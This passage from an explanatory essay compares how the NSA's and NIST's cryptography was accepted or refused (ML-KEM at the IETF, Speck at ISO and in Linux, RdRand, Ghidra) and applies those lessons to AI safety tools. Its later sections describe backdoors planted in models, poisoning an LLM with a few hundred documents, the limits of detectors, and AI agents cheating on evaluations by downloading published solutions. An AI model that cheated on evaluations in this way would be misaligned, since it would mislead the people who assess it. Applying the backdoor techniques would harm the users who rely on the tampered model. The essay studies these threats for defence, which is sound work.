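Most browsers now use a "hybrid", in which the two computers agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an elliptic-curve method called X25519, then combine the two. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to read the traffic. In an October 2025 post, which iang (2025) passed on to a mailing list in *NSA up to their old tricks*, Bernstein recalls that Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real connections in a similar hybrid with elliptic curves. When SIKE was broken, the elliptic curves still protected that data.

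The second layer adds little overhead. Lee (2026), another opponent of the proposal, says in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that it adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. An ML-KEM-768 public key already takes up 1,184 bytes, so the second layer increases that by less than 3%.

The NSA nevertheless requires ML-KEM for national security systems and does not require a second layer, which gives suppliers a reason to build a version without one. In an April 2026 complaint on cr.yp.to, Bernstein wrote that the agency "is trying to buy IETF endorsement of weakened cryptography". He sees this as a repeat of Dual_EC_DRBG, a bad design that spread through government purchasing.

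His critics have a good answer to the suggestion of a back door. Schmieg argues that a back door only its maker can use needs a secret key, and that ML-KEM has nowhere to put one. Dual_EC_DRBG gave every user the same unexplained Q, whereas in ML-KEM each user's computer generates the corresponding large table of numbers afresh from a random seed. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, adds in *NSA and IETF, Part 2* (2025) that the NSA requires the same algorithm for its own top-secret data. That requirement alone would not rule out a back door with a secret key, but it is much stronger evidence when combined with Schmieg's argument, because China and Russia could also exploit a weakness that needed no secret key.

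But as Williams (2025) points out in *NSA up to their old tricks*, Bernstein says only that ML-KEM might turn out to be weak, not that it has a back door. Nobody can rule out a weakness in a fairly new kind of mathematics, and a proof that the design has no room for a secret key does not address that possibility.

Other replies concern what the IETF is doing. Huitema (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, notes that the hybrid is on the standards track and has the IETF's recommendation, while the standalone version would be an informational document with no recommendation. Dukhovni argued in the same discussion that the standalone version would only give a stable specification to people who have already decided to use ML-KEM alone. Two industry bodies, one for mobile networks and one for Wi-Fi, asked the IETF to publish it.

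The procedure was also disputed. In the IETF, the chairs of a working group judge whether it has reached "rough consensus" rather than holding a vote, and here they asked three times. In 2025 they found no consensus to publish the document "as is". After the second call, in February 2026, Lee counted 22 people against publication and 21 in favour. A third call opened in June, and one of the supporters was an NSA employee who had never written to the group's mailing list before. On his cr.yp.to campaign page (2026), Bernstein accused the other side of packing the discussion with supporters, though he also urged his readers to join the list and object.

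On 19 July the co-chair Joseph Salowey declared rough consensus. Ivezic's *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's post-quantum team and had objected to the proposal, asked how they got that figure. Salowey declined to release any further analysis. Ivezic, a consultant, thinks the decision was defensible but the counting wasn't. That seems right, because a body that cites a fraction should be able to explain it, especially when some participants already suspect a spy agency of influencing the outcome.

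*ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) was awaiting publication by October 2026. It now includes a warning that a computer using ML-KEM reveals some of its raw random numbers to the computer at the other end, so a bad random number generator could expose its internal state. The warning cites Checkoway and colleagues' attacks on Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Trust or dependence

Kostyuk and Landau give three reasons why NIST kept its position. First, it reformed quickly and fairly openly. Second, it had built up goodwill since AES, and people who had worked with it tended to see Dual_EC_DRBG as something the NSA had done to it. Steve Lipner, who served on the 2014 panel, described the affair as something "that happened" to NIST. Third, no other body could do the job. A European project had run a similar search for algorithms from 2000, but it was a research project with no plan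 to replace NIST.

The third reason makes the other two hard to test, because if people have no alternative, their continued use of NIST's standards shows little about what they think of NIST. Federal agencies and their suppliers have to use the standards, and ordinary users rarely choose which ones they use. Antipov's *ML-KEM* cites Cloudflare figures from late 2026 in which up to two thirds of human traffic on Cloudflare's network used the hybrid, but browsers select it automatically.

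The cryptographers' behaviour is better evidence, since they chose to spend years designing and attacking algorithms for NIST, but they had motives besides trust. One cryptographer told Kostyuk and Landau that if NIST picks an algorithm, people use it "all over the world". Farrell (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, was amazed that so many academics had joined a NIST process so soon after Dual_EC_DRBG. Part of the explanation is that they did not need to trust the agency very much, because they could attack every entry themselves and read NIST's reasons for choosing among the entries that withstood attack.

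Salz made much the same point in that discussion, saying he had heard nobody dispute that the post-quantum standards came from an open global competition. He was less accurate in saying that NIST once had to follow the NSA's recommendations. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST could have refused Dual_EC_DRBG.

People have also used alternatives to NIST's standards where good ones exist. The current version of TLS offers ChaCha20, a cipher by Bernstein, as well as AES. The most common way to adopt ML-KEM, NIST's new standard, is to pair it with X25519, which was also designed by Bernstein, one of the standard's fiercest critics. Engineers chose the pairing mainly because ML-KEM is new, but it also protects anyone who doubts NIST. Overall, the record suggests that people trust the public process considerably, trust the agency itself less, and depend a good deal on both.

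### Whether the method suits AI safety tools

In 2023, DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a public competition offering millions of dollars for AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. To score, a system had to produce an input that triggered a flaw, and it earned more for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. About 40 teams entered the 2024 semifinal, and seven reached the final.

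DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Together, the finalists found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The finalists had to publish their systems as open source, and DARPA offered another $1.4 million to help get them into use.

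A maintainer who receives one of these patches does not have to trust DARPA or the team. She can run the input to reproduce the crash, then apply the patch and check that the crash is gone. She still has to review the patch for new problems, as she would any other. Adopting a whole system that scans her project and proposes changes is a bigger decision. DARPA's headline results cover how the systems performed in the contest, but not how many patches maintainers accepted or how many projects went on to run the systems themselves.

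This competition and the one for AES both depended on a clear definition of a successful attack. An attack on a cipher succeeds if it recovers the key, or otherwise defeats the encryption, with less work than trying every key. Experts can check that an attack works even if they disagree about whether it is practical.

AI safety tools mostly lack such a definition of a successful attack. If a tester got a classifier meant to block dangerous chemistry advice to pass an answer that was vague, partly wrong and available in textbooks, judges would disagree about whether the attack had succeeded or the answer was harmless. An organiser could write a rule to settle the matter, but the rule would then decide who won, and an agency that wanted a weak tool to win could write the rule to favour it.

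The definition would also have to cover how often an attack succeeds. Cryptographers would discard a cipher if an attacker could read one message in a hundred. A classifier that stops 99% of attempts might be the best available, yet somebody who tries 300 wordings, each with a 1% chance, has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The rules would have to specify how many attempts the attacker gets and what she knows about the classifier. If the model is open-weight, she may run it without the classifier, and it is unclear whether that should count against the classifier.

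Time is another obstacle to testing AI safeguards this way. NIST took about four years to choose AES and eight to publish its first post-quantum standards, and much of the confidence in the winners comes from those years of failed attacks. AES has stayed the same since 2001, but developers replace AI models within months, and a safeguard that withstood attacks on one model may fail on the next.

Competitions should work better for narrower tasks. In a test like AgentDojo, the organisers can check, for example, whether a hijacked agent sent a file. A contest to detect back doors can use models in which the organisers have planted them, as IARPA's programme did. Outsiders can check the score in both cases, but they still have to ask whether the planted problems resemble real ones.

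Some of NIST's reforms can be applied without defining an attack. For any tool, an agency can name everyone who helped write a test, publish the advice it received and answer comments in public. But NISTIR 7977 covers cryptographic standards, so it does not oblige NIST's AI testing centre to do any of this for its software.

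## When open-source projects reject or keep government code

Open-source maintainers can refuse a government's code, unlike the federal agencies bound by NIST's standards, and they usually argue about it on public mailing lists. One of the fullest records of such an argument concerns Speck, an NSA cipher that Linux's developers added in June 2018 and removed before the end of the year.

### A cipher for phones without encryption

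NSA researchers began work on Speck and a sister cipher, Simon, in 2011 and published both in June 2013, the month the first Snowden stories appeared. Both are block ciphers, which use a secret key to scramble data in fixed-size blocks. The researchers designed them for devices with very little computing power, Simon for hardware and Speck for software. In *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs*, the NSA advised using AES-256 on any device that could run it.

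Speck splits each block into two halves, x and y, and puts them through many identical rounds. In the version Google chose, which has 128-bit blocks and a 256-bit key, one round is:

- new x = (x rotated right by 8 bits + y) XOR k
- new y = (y rotated left by 3 bits) XOR new x

Here k is a number calculated from the key, and XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. After 34 rounds the block should look random to anyone without the key.

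Google wanted Speck for the cheapest Android phones, many of them sold in developing countries. Their older processors ran AES too slowly, so manufacturers shipped them without encrypting stored data. Biggers (2018), the Google engineer who wrote the Linux version of Speck, pointed out in *crypto: Speck support* that it would replace no encryption at all, rather than a better cipher. He needed at least 50 megabytes per second even on a smartwatch, and colleagues were pressing for nearly 100. One alternative, Threefish, ran more than four times slower than his Speck code in his test. Biggers admitted that he had not written an optimised version of Threefish, because optimising a single cipher could take a week.

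### What ISO's delegates wanted explained

In 2014 the United States proposed the ciphers Simon and Speck for an ISO standard on lightweight cryptography. Ashur and Luykx, two Belgian-based cryptographers who took part as experts, describe what followed in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. Their account is partisan, since they opposed the ciphers and called a 2018 talk *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*. The NSA's much shorter account reports the same outcome.

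The designers of a cipher normally publish a rationale that lists the attacks they tried and explains choices such as the number of rounds. Other cryptographers can then skip the attacks that failed and tell whether a new one would have surprised the designers. The NSA gave no security rationale in 2013. About half the experts who commented said they did not yet fully understand the ciphers' security. At a meeting in Jaipur in 2015, Louis Wingers of the NSA replied that providing a rationale was not the designer's job. As one of the project's editors, Wingers was also responsible for resolving objections to it. Ashur and Luykx recall that the head of the American delegation, who had also worked on standardising Dual_EC_DRBG, said the agency had apologised for that affair and it was time to move on.

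In June 2017 the designers finally published a rationale, *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK*, by Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues. It stated that every version had a security margin of more than 25%, meaning that more than a quarter of the rounds were beyond the reach of known attacks. ISO's experts tried to check this from the document's own figures. For the largest version of Simon, which has 72 rounds, the designers wrote that the best single statistical pattern fades out after 37. They "very conservatively" allowed 50% more for patterns that reinforce one another, which gives 55.5 rounds. An attacker can usually add a round at each end, which brings the total to 57.5 and leaves a margin of only 20%.

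The designers then revised the 50% to 25%, explaining that readers had mistaken an upper bound for an exact value. The same calculation now gave 48.25 rounds and a margin of 33%, so the claim now held. But the designers based the new figure on internal analysis they did not publish, so the experts could not check it. For Speck, the experts' estimates came to 18% at most. When the experts raised the discrepancies in Berlin that October, the NSA's editors said any native English speaker would have understood the document, and refused to elaborate.

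The editors also declined to answer when asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. An intelligence agency may have good reasons not to discuss its codebreaking, but the delegates had to decide without the answers.

Countries voted for the proposal three times, by 15 to 8, 15 to 7 and 14 to 8, with many abstentions. Only the second vote passed the two-thirds majority at which ISO's rules let officials presume consensus, and the objections continued. In Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. According to the closing statement, the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security. Unlike NIST with Dual_EC_DRBG, the delegates refused to standardise something that outsiders could not adequately assess.

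The critics did not object to every government cipher. Tech Monitor reported that when people asked Ashur why he seemed content with Russian and Chinese algorithms, he called the NSA's behaviour "outrageously adversarial" and complained that it would not explain three matrices used to generate constants in Simon. ISO was not unanimous either. A different ISO group had been considering the ciphers for radio-frequency tags, and ISO published both in that standard in October 2018.

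### No known break

Nobody has published a practical attack on the full version of either cipher. In July 2026, *CryptanalysisBench*, a test of whether language models can break ciphers, still listed the smallest versions of both among designs with no known practical break. The best attack it gives for the smallest version of Speck covers 14 of the 22 rounds and would take about 2⁶⁰ steps. On most larger versions, published attacks leave a quarter to a third of the rounds untouched. The 18% figure that worried ISO's experts was an estimate of how far attacks might reach, and no attack had reached that far.

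A back door like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG would also be hard to hide in Speck because, as Biggers noted, the cipher has no "magic numbers" except 8 and 3. Speck could still have a subtler weakness that only the NSA had noticed. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that the ciphers had back doors.

After the ISO project ended, the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* stated that the agency knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the two ciphers, and that it had certified the versions with 256-bit keys for national security systems. This answers most of the second question that the agency's editors had refused to answer in Berlin, and might have won over a few delegates if the agency had said it there.

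### How Linux dropped Speck

On 24 April 2018, as news of ISO's decision spread, the developer Jason Donenfeld asked Linux to remove Speck. In *crypto: remove Speck*, Donenfeld (2018) wrote that nobody should start using it by accident. Biggers asked whether he would also remove SM4, a Chinese government cipher that Linux had just added. Donenfeld replied that he did not object to government designs as such and that he accepted SHA-2, for example, a family of hash functions from the NSA. He was bothered that the NSA had not justified many of its decisions about Speck and that respected academics had reservations.

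Biggers answered that the 2017 rationale contained more information than many rival ciphers' designers had published, and that the controversy had attracted an unusual amount of outside analysis. He repeatedly asked for a concrete alternative. Others on the list suggested some, but none met his speed requirement.

Linux's maintainers rejected Donenfeld's patch. In May, after ISO's refusal, they even accepted another patch from Biggers that extended Speck to file encryption. Anyone building a kernel could leave the code out, and Google was committed to using it.

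In August, Biggers announced that Google had changed its mind and Android devices would not use Speck. Donenfeld sent a second removal patch, which deleted more than 2,500 lines, and this time Biggers agreed. He wrote that "enough people didn't *want* Speck" that Google could not offer it, though he knew of no back door and stood by his technical assessment. One participant, Jeffrey Walton, objected that removing ciphers for political reasons would put the Chinese ones at risk too. Developers removed Speck from version 4.20, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA-Designed Speck Algorithm to Be Removed From Linux 4.20*, and in November Kroah-Hartman (2018) queued the same change for version 4.19.

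Theodore Ts'o called the whole argument "purely political". Ard Biesheuvel, another kernel developer, said he had approved the removal only because the code's contributor and main intended user no longer wanted it. Both descriptions fit, because public distrust persuaded Google to give up Speck, and the maintainers then removed code that nobody used. If Google had still wanted Speck, the maintainers would probably have kept it.

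### Adiantum, the replacement

Google's cryptographers had already considered adapting ChaCha, Bernstein's fast cipher, to disk encryption. ChaCha generates a stream of random-looking bits and XORs it with the data. Disk encryption normally leaves no room to store a fresh nonce, the value that changes the stream, for each write, so a phone that overwrote part of its disk would reuse the same stream. Someone with copies of both encrypted versions could then XOR them together, which cancels the stream and reveals where the data differ.

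Paul Crowley's solution was to make the stream depend on the data. To encrypt a 4,096-byte piece of a disk, the phone hashes the first 4,080 bytes, adds the result to the last 16, and encrypts those 16 with AES. It uses the result as ChaCha's nonce to encrypt the first 4,080 bytes, then hashes the encrypted bytes and subtracts that hash from the last 16. Changing one bit of the original therefore changes the whole encrypted piece unpredictably, although the phone runs AES, the slow part, only once.

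Google first called this method HPolyC, and Biggers reported that the fastest version slightly outperformed Speck on a common low-end processor. Linux Journal's *Disk Encryption for Low-End Hardware* reported that its successor, Adiantum, was another 20% faster. Adiantum became part of Linux 5.0, as LWN reported in *Adiantum* (2019), and Google required every new phone that shipped with Android 10 to encrypt its storage.

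Adiantum has a mathematical proof that, within stated limits, anyone who could break it could also break ChaCha or AES. A sceptic who accepts those two ciphers only has to check the proof and doesn't need to judge Google's motives. Biggers told readers they did not have to trust the company, and advised them not to use HPolyC in products until others had reviewed it. The NSA never offered ISO anything comparable for Speck, although Speck was a new cipher and a proof of this kind has to build on older ones.

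Refusing Speck therefore led to a better result than accepting it would have, but Donenfeld could not have known that in April. If Crowley's idea had failed, the refusal would have hurt owners of cheap phones, who had no part in the argument.

### Intel's random number instruction

RdRand is an instruction on Intel's processors that supplies random numbers, and nobody outside Intel could inspect it. In September 2013, after the Snowden documents appeared, a petition asked Linux to stop using RdRand in case the NSA had tampered with it.

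Torvalds (2013) replied on the petition site by asking where he could start a petition to raise people's IQ, then explained that RdRand was only one of many inputs. Suppose Linux XORs a bit from RdRand with one from the timing of keystrokes. If the timing bit is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so is the result, even if a spy knows the RdRand bit, because XOR with a known bit either flips the timing bit or leaves it unchanged. This assumes that the chip does not choose its bit after seeing the timing bit, but a chip malicious enough to do that could harm its owner in simpler ways.

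Ts'o had protected this arrangement earlier. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linus Says No Backdoor in Linux*, Intel wanted Linux's main random number source to rely on RdRand alone, and he refused. Linux kept most of the benefit of the hardware, and its developers didn't have to decide whether Intel was honest.

Torvalds had also told the petitioners to read the code. A month later, *Insecurities in the Linux /dev/random* (Schneier, 2013) publicised research that found weaknesses in how that code estimated and mixed randomness. The weaknesses were unrelated to RdRand, and it was unclear whether anyone could exploit them. In 2018 Ts'o added a setting that lets whoever builds the kernel decide whether to rely on the processor's random numbers at startup.

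### Ghidra and coreboot

The NSA had an easier time with Ghidra, which it released at a security conference in March 2019. Ghidra turns a finished program back into something resembling source code, so analysts can work out what malware does. Within hours, Matthew Hickey, a British security researcher, found that its debugging mode opened a network port through which another computer could run commands. Some people called this a back door, but the mode was off by default, the setting was in a readable start-up script, and Hickey's fix changed one line. Anyone competent who was planting a back door would have hidden it better, particularly from users who analyze software professionally.

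The agency published the full source code a month later. Ghidra's main rival, IDA Pro, cost thousands of dollars with its decompilers, and many analysts adopted the free tool. That year, Cisco's researchers released a plug-in that let people use Ghidra's decompiler inside IDA. As with Inspect, people could want the tool without thinking well of the agency.

Also in 2019, Eugene Myers of the NSA began submitting code to coreboot, open-source firmware that starts a computer before the operating system loads. Intel-type processors have a special mode in which firmware can do things hidden from the operating system. Myers's code added support for a monitor, based on an Intel design, that confines whatever runs in this mode. Coreboot's developers reviewed his patches in public and merged them in early 2020. The feature is off unless someone building the firmware turns it on, so the developers'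 acceptance of the code is not evidence that many computers run it.

### When sanctions decide who may contribute

A project's freedom to choose has legal limits. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of Linux's senior developers, removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the list of kernel maintainers. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and said the people removed could return if they supplied sufficient documentation. Torvalds refused to reverse the change and dismissed many of the complaints as the work of Russian trolls.

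A few days later another developer, James Bottomley, passed on advice from the Linux Foundation's lawyers that people could not be on the list of maintainers if their employer was under US sanctions or owned by a sanctioned company. No one had accused these maintainers of writing bad code, and their code stayed in Linux.

The foundation is American, so American law determined who could hold a position of trust in a project used worldwide. A developer in Moscow or Beijing could reasonably conclude that the US government has influence over Linux that does not depend on code from the NSA.

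### What separates acceptance from refusal

Excluding the sanctions, there are six decisions to compare: Speck at ISO, Speck in Linux, RdRand, Ghidra, coreboot and SELinux. The sample is small, half of it comes from one project, and every case involves the NSA or fear of it. Projects that quietly ignored an offer of government code left nothing to study. Comparing these cases can rule out some simple explanations but cannot show how much each factor matters.

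Making code optional clearly helps it get accepted. SELinux, the coreboot monitor and Speck were all added as features that people could leave out. Linux later removed Speck, though, because even optional code needs someone who wants it. ISO delegates were stricter than Linux's maintainers, even though an ISO standard also lets users choose among ciphers. Buyers everywhere would have taken ISO's approval as a sign that Speck was sound, whereas Linux includes many ciphers without recommending them.

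The availability of alternatives affected the two Speck decisions differently. ISO's lightweight standard already contained two ciphers, so its delegates gave up little by refusing to add more. Google had no other cipher that was fast enough in April, and it stopped defending Speck once it had HPolyC. The high price of the alternative to Ghidra encouraged people to accept the NSA's tool.

Poor explanation did the most visible damage at ISO, where delegates gave it as their reason for cancelling the project. But the NSA also published little about how it designed SHA-2, and Donenfeld was happy with SHA-2. It had been through years of public attack before the Snowden leaks, so a long record may partly make up for a missing rationale. The agency still has trouble explaining itself. When it issued new encryption guidance in December 2026, Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*,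 called it "not very clear" and referred readers to outside experts to interpret it.

Conduct is hard to separate from explanation, since the refusal to explain was much of what offended the delegates. Conduct mattered more because NSA staff were asking for a favour while also editing the document. Torvalds was ruder than any of them and lost nothing by it, because the decision was already his to make. Good conduct doesn't prove good intentions either. Whoever planted the xz back door, discovered in 2024, had spent about two years as a helpful contributor.

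The likely harm from a failure only partly explains how projects receive government code. It fits the different receptions of Speck and Ghidra, since a flaw in Speck could have exposed the data on millions of phones, while a cautious analyst can run Ghidra on a computer with no network connection. But it does not explain why coreboot's maintainers accepted Myers's patches with little fuss, since hostile code in firmware could control the whole machine and survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

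## Why reading the code is not enough for AI

Coreboot's developers could read every line of the NSA's patches before accepting them. A reviewer of a trained AI model cannot do the same, even if the author has published everything. Suppose a government agency releases a safeguard classifier that blocks requests for help with building weapons, in the form of a short program and a large file of weights. The program converts a message into numbers, combines them with the weights to get a score, and blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. A programmer can check the program in an afternoon, but it would be identical if the classifier had been carelessly trained or sabotaged, because everything the classifier has learned is in the weights.

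An SELinux administrator can check whether the web server can read Alice's tax return by looking for a rule that allows it. Nobody can look up which messages a classifier would let through in the same way, because its weights act together and most of them affect the scores of many different messages.

Users can test the classifier instead. If it misjudges 50 of 1,000 messages, its error rate on similar messages is about 5%, give or take one or two points. Testing measures ordinary mistakes well, but it can miss even accidental damage. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often did not detect the change. Testing is almost useless against a back door that responds only to a trigger, such as an odd phrase that nobody would type by chance, because the test messages will not contain the trigger.

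### What cryptographers have proved

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a careful customer could always find a back door. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change any application slightly and get the decision it wants. If the bank checks the model's accuracy on real applications, the model passes.

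One of their results covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. For any classifier, a dishonest trainer can produce a tampered version that behaves the same on every input the bank could feasibly find. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also depends on. This method does not hide the tampering from someone who examines the model's internal structure, so publishing the weights would help here, but the examiner still could not work out an input that sets off the back door.

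The other result matters more for open-weight models because it holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. For certain simple networks, no efficient test can distinguish a tampered model from an untampered one without solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. For one type of network, that problem is in the same family as the one that protects ML-KEM, NIST's new encryption standard. The trainer can use the agreed method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that training starts from. As with the point Q in Dual_EC_DRBG, outsiders see numbers that look random and cannot tell how the author chose them.

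These proofs have important limits. The result for published weights covers networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of calculation between input and output), but modern language models have dozens. Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that this back door would survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in one of the constructions an outsider without the key could manipulate the model at least as well as the key's owner.

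Bogdanov and colleagues removed some of these limits. Their proof covers networks with many layers, if the first layer is random and fixed and the rest meet certain mathematical conditions. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether such a model had a back door. Only the key's owner can feasibly find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. Other researchers have extended the theory to language models, but their techniques are far too slow to use.

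Nobody has shown that any real safeguard classifier contains such a back door, or that a classifier of the usual design could contain one. But if the assumptions hold, no scanner can be guaranteed to find every back door in every kind of model.

### Poisoned training data

A model can also acquire a back door without its developers' knowledge. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents hoping developers will collect them. Researchers used to assume the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

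Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays about the same as models grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

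The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model did about as well on standard tests as before, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

The back door in the study produced gibberish, which is fairly harmless. The study did not test whether a back door from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that commercial models go through later. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the back door. The largest model was also small by current standards.

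This study's authors came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national centre for AI research) and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff were among the lead authors. The team published the finding but held back code and data that might help an attacker. An agency that wanted to exploit this weakness quietly would have had little reason to publicise it. The study also shows that the AI Security Institute's staff understand back doors well. A sceptic could hold that against them, but they would need that knowledge to defend against back doors.

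*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels on poisoned examples cannot hide the trigger rule as securely as a cryptographic key. If the model could learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples could learn it the same way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. But the defender must first get examples that set off the back door, which may be the hardest part.

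The proof does not cover a trainer who tampers with the weights or the random numbers, and an agency that trains its own classifier controls both. So Kaneko's result gives more reassurance about an outsider who poisons the agency's data than about the agency itself.

### How well detection works

TrojAI, which IARPA funded and NIST helped to test, is the largest public attempt to find back doors in finished models. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. The evaluators produced collections of clean and tampered models and kept some of them secret to test the detectors that research teams submitted.

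The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but does much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, particularly as the models grew.

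A perfect score on one collection of back doors did not guarantee that a detector would work on another. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from tampered ones perfectly. When the evaluators then tried those detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round, though, a similar change had made little difference to most detectors.

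Detectors for image models often failed on language models, and many needed retuning for each round. The programme only covered models with up to about seven billion parameters. Removing back doors was also unsolved, since the teams could make a trigger less effective but could not be certain the model was completely clean.

Later work is more encouraging. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with back doors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as one in five.

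A clean scan is reassuring only about back doors like the ones in the test. The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers and may miss triggers that depend on context.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that looks for a back door's trigger by reading a model's weights without running the model. In tests on two small language models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary back doors. It did less well on eight models trained with a penalty meant to defeat it. Traces of the trigger remained in their weights, but the method's overall ranking no longer put the trigger first.

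Some methods give a reviewer only a clue about what triggers a hidden behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method did not find the lines, but it pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which would at least show a reviewer where to look.

A reviewer who finds a back door's trigger may still not know how to disable the back door. Researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, trained models to switch from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. They report in *LLM Forensics* (2026) that some patterns inside the models indicated almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. But those patterns did not necessarily control the switch, so suppressing them could leave the back door working.

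In all these studies, researchers had planted the back doors. Nobody knows how the detectors would perform against a capable agency that had studied them first.

Defenders can sometimes remove a back door without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except for some secret pairs, and you need 27 + 45. You pick a random number, say 30, and ask the program for 27 + 30 and 45 − 30. You then ask it to add the results, 57 and 15, to get 72. Whoever planted the errors could not have known which sums you would ask for, and repeating this with other random numbers makes a wrong answer very unlikely. The method works because addition follows a simple rule. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical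 functions, and nobody has found such a function for deciding whether a message is dangerous.

### Scores that depend on choices

Evaluation tools avoid much of this difficulty because most of them are ordinary code. But a user who has read all of Inspect's code and knows that it records and scores answers correctly still cannot tell whether a score means what its publisher claims, because that also depends on the tasks and the grader.

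In an invented example, an agency sends two models 100 requests that a safe model should not help with. Model A refuses 80 and gives usable help with 20. Model B refuses 60, gives vague answers to 30 and gives usable help with 10. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very harmful), a grader rates each refusal 0, each vague answer 4 and each usable answer 9.

| | Refusals | Vague answers | Usable help | Safe answers if 3 or more counts as harmful | Safe answers if 5 or more counts as harmful |
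|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Model B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 90 |

Model A ranks well ahead under a strict grading threshold of 3, but model B ranks first under a lenient threshold of 5. The strict threshold is defensible because a determined person might piece together several vague answers. The lenient one is also defensible, because vague answers rarely help anybody do harm and model A gives usable help twice as often as model B. An agency that favoured one of the models could therefore pick the threshold that ranked it first without lying.

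Like Q, the threshold is a number that the author chose and may not have explained. But anyone with the graded answers can try another threshold and see whether the ranking changes, whereas cryptographers could not find out what was hidden in Q.

The choice of tasks can have the same effect. If model A's 20 failures were all about hacking, a test with fewer hacking questions would make it look safer. Outsiders can argue about this as long as they can see the questions.

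Agencies have a good reason to keep some test questions secret. A developer may train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then score well from memory. CAISI, as NIST's testing centre was called in 2025, used its own version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit known software flaws. CAISI said this version combined some of the public tasks with private ones. Outsiders could not check whether the private tasks were fair or contained mistakes.

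Mistakes can also survive in public tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests check the results. OpenAI stopped using it in 2026 after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited, according to the trade publication R&D World. Anyone could have read those tests, and developers had been quoting scores from them for well over a year.

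### When models cheat

A score can mislead even if the agency is honest and the code works as written. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI searched records of its past evaluations for cheating. They define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator has built it, whether or not the model breaks a stated rule or intends to deceive anyone.

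Some models looked up the answers to test problems. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published solution and submitted the secret string it contained. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, OpenAI's o3 looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix.

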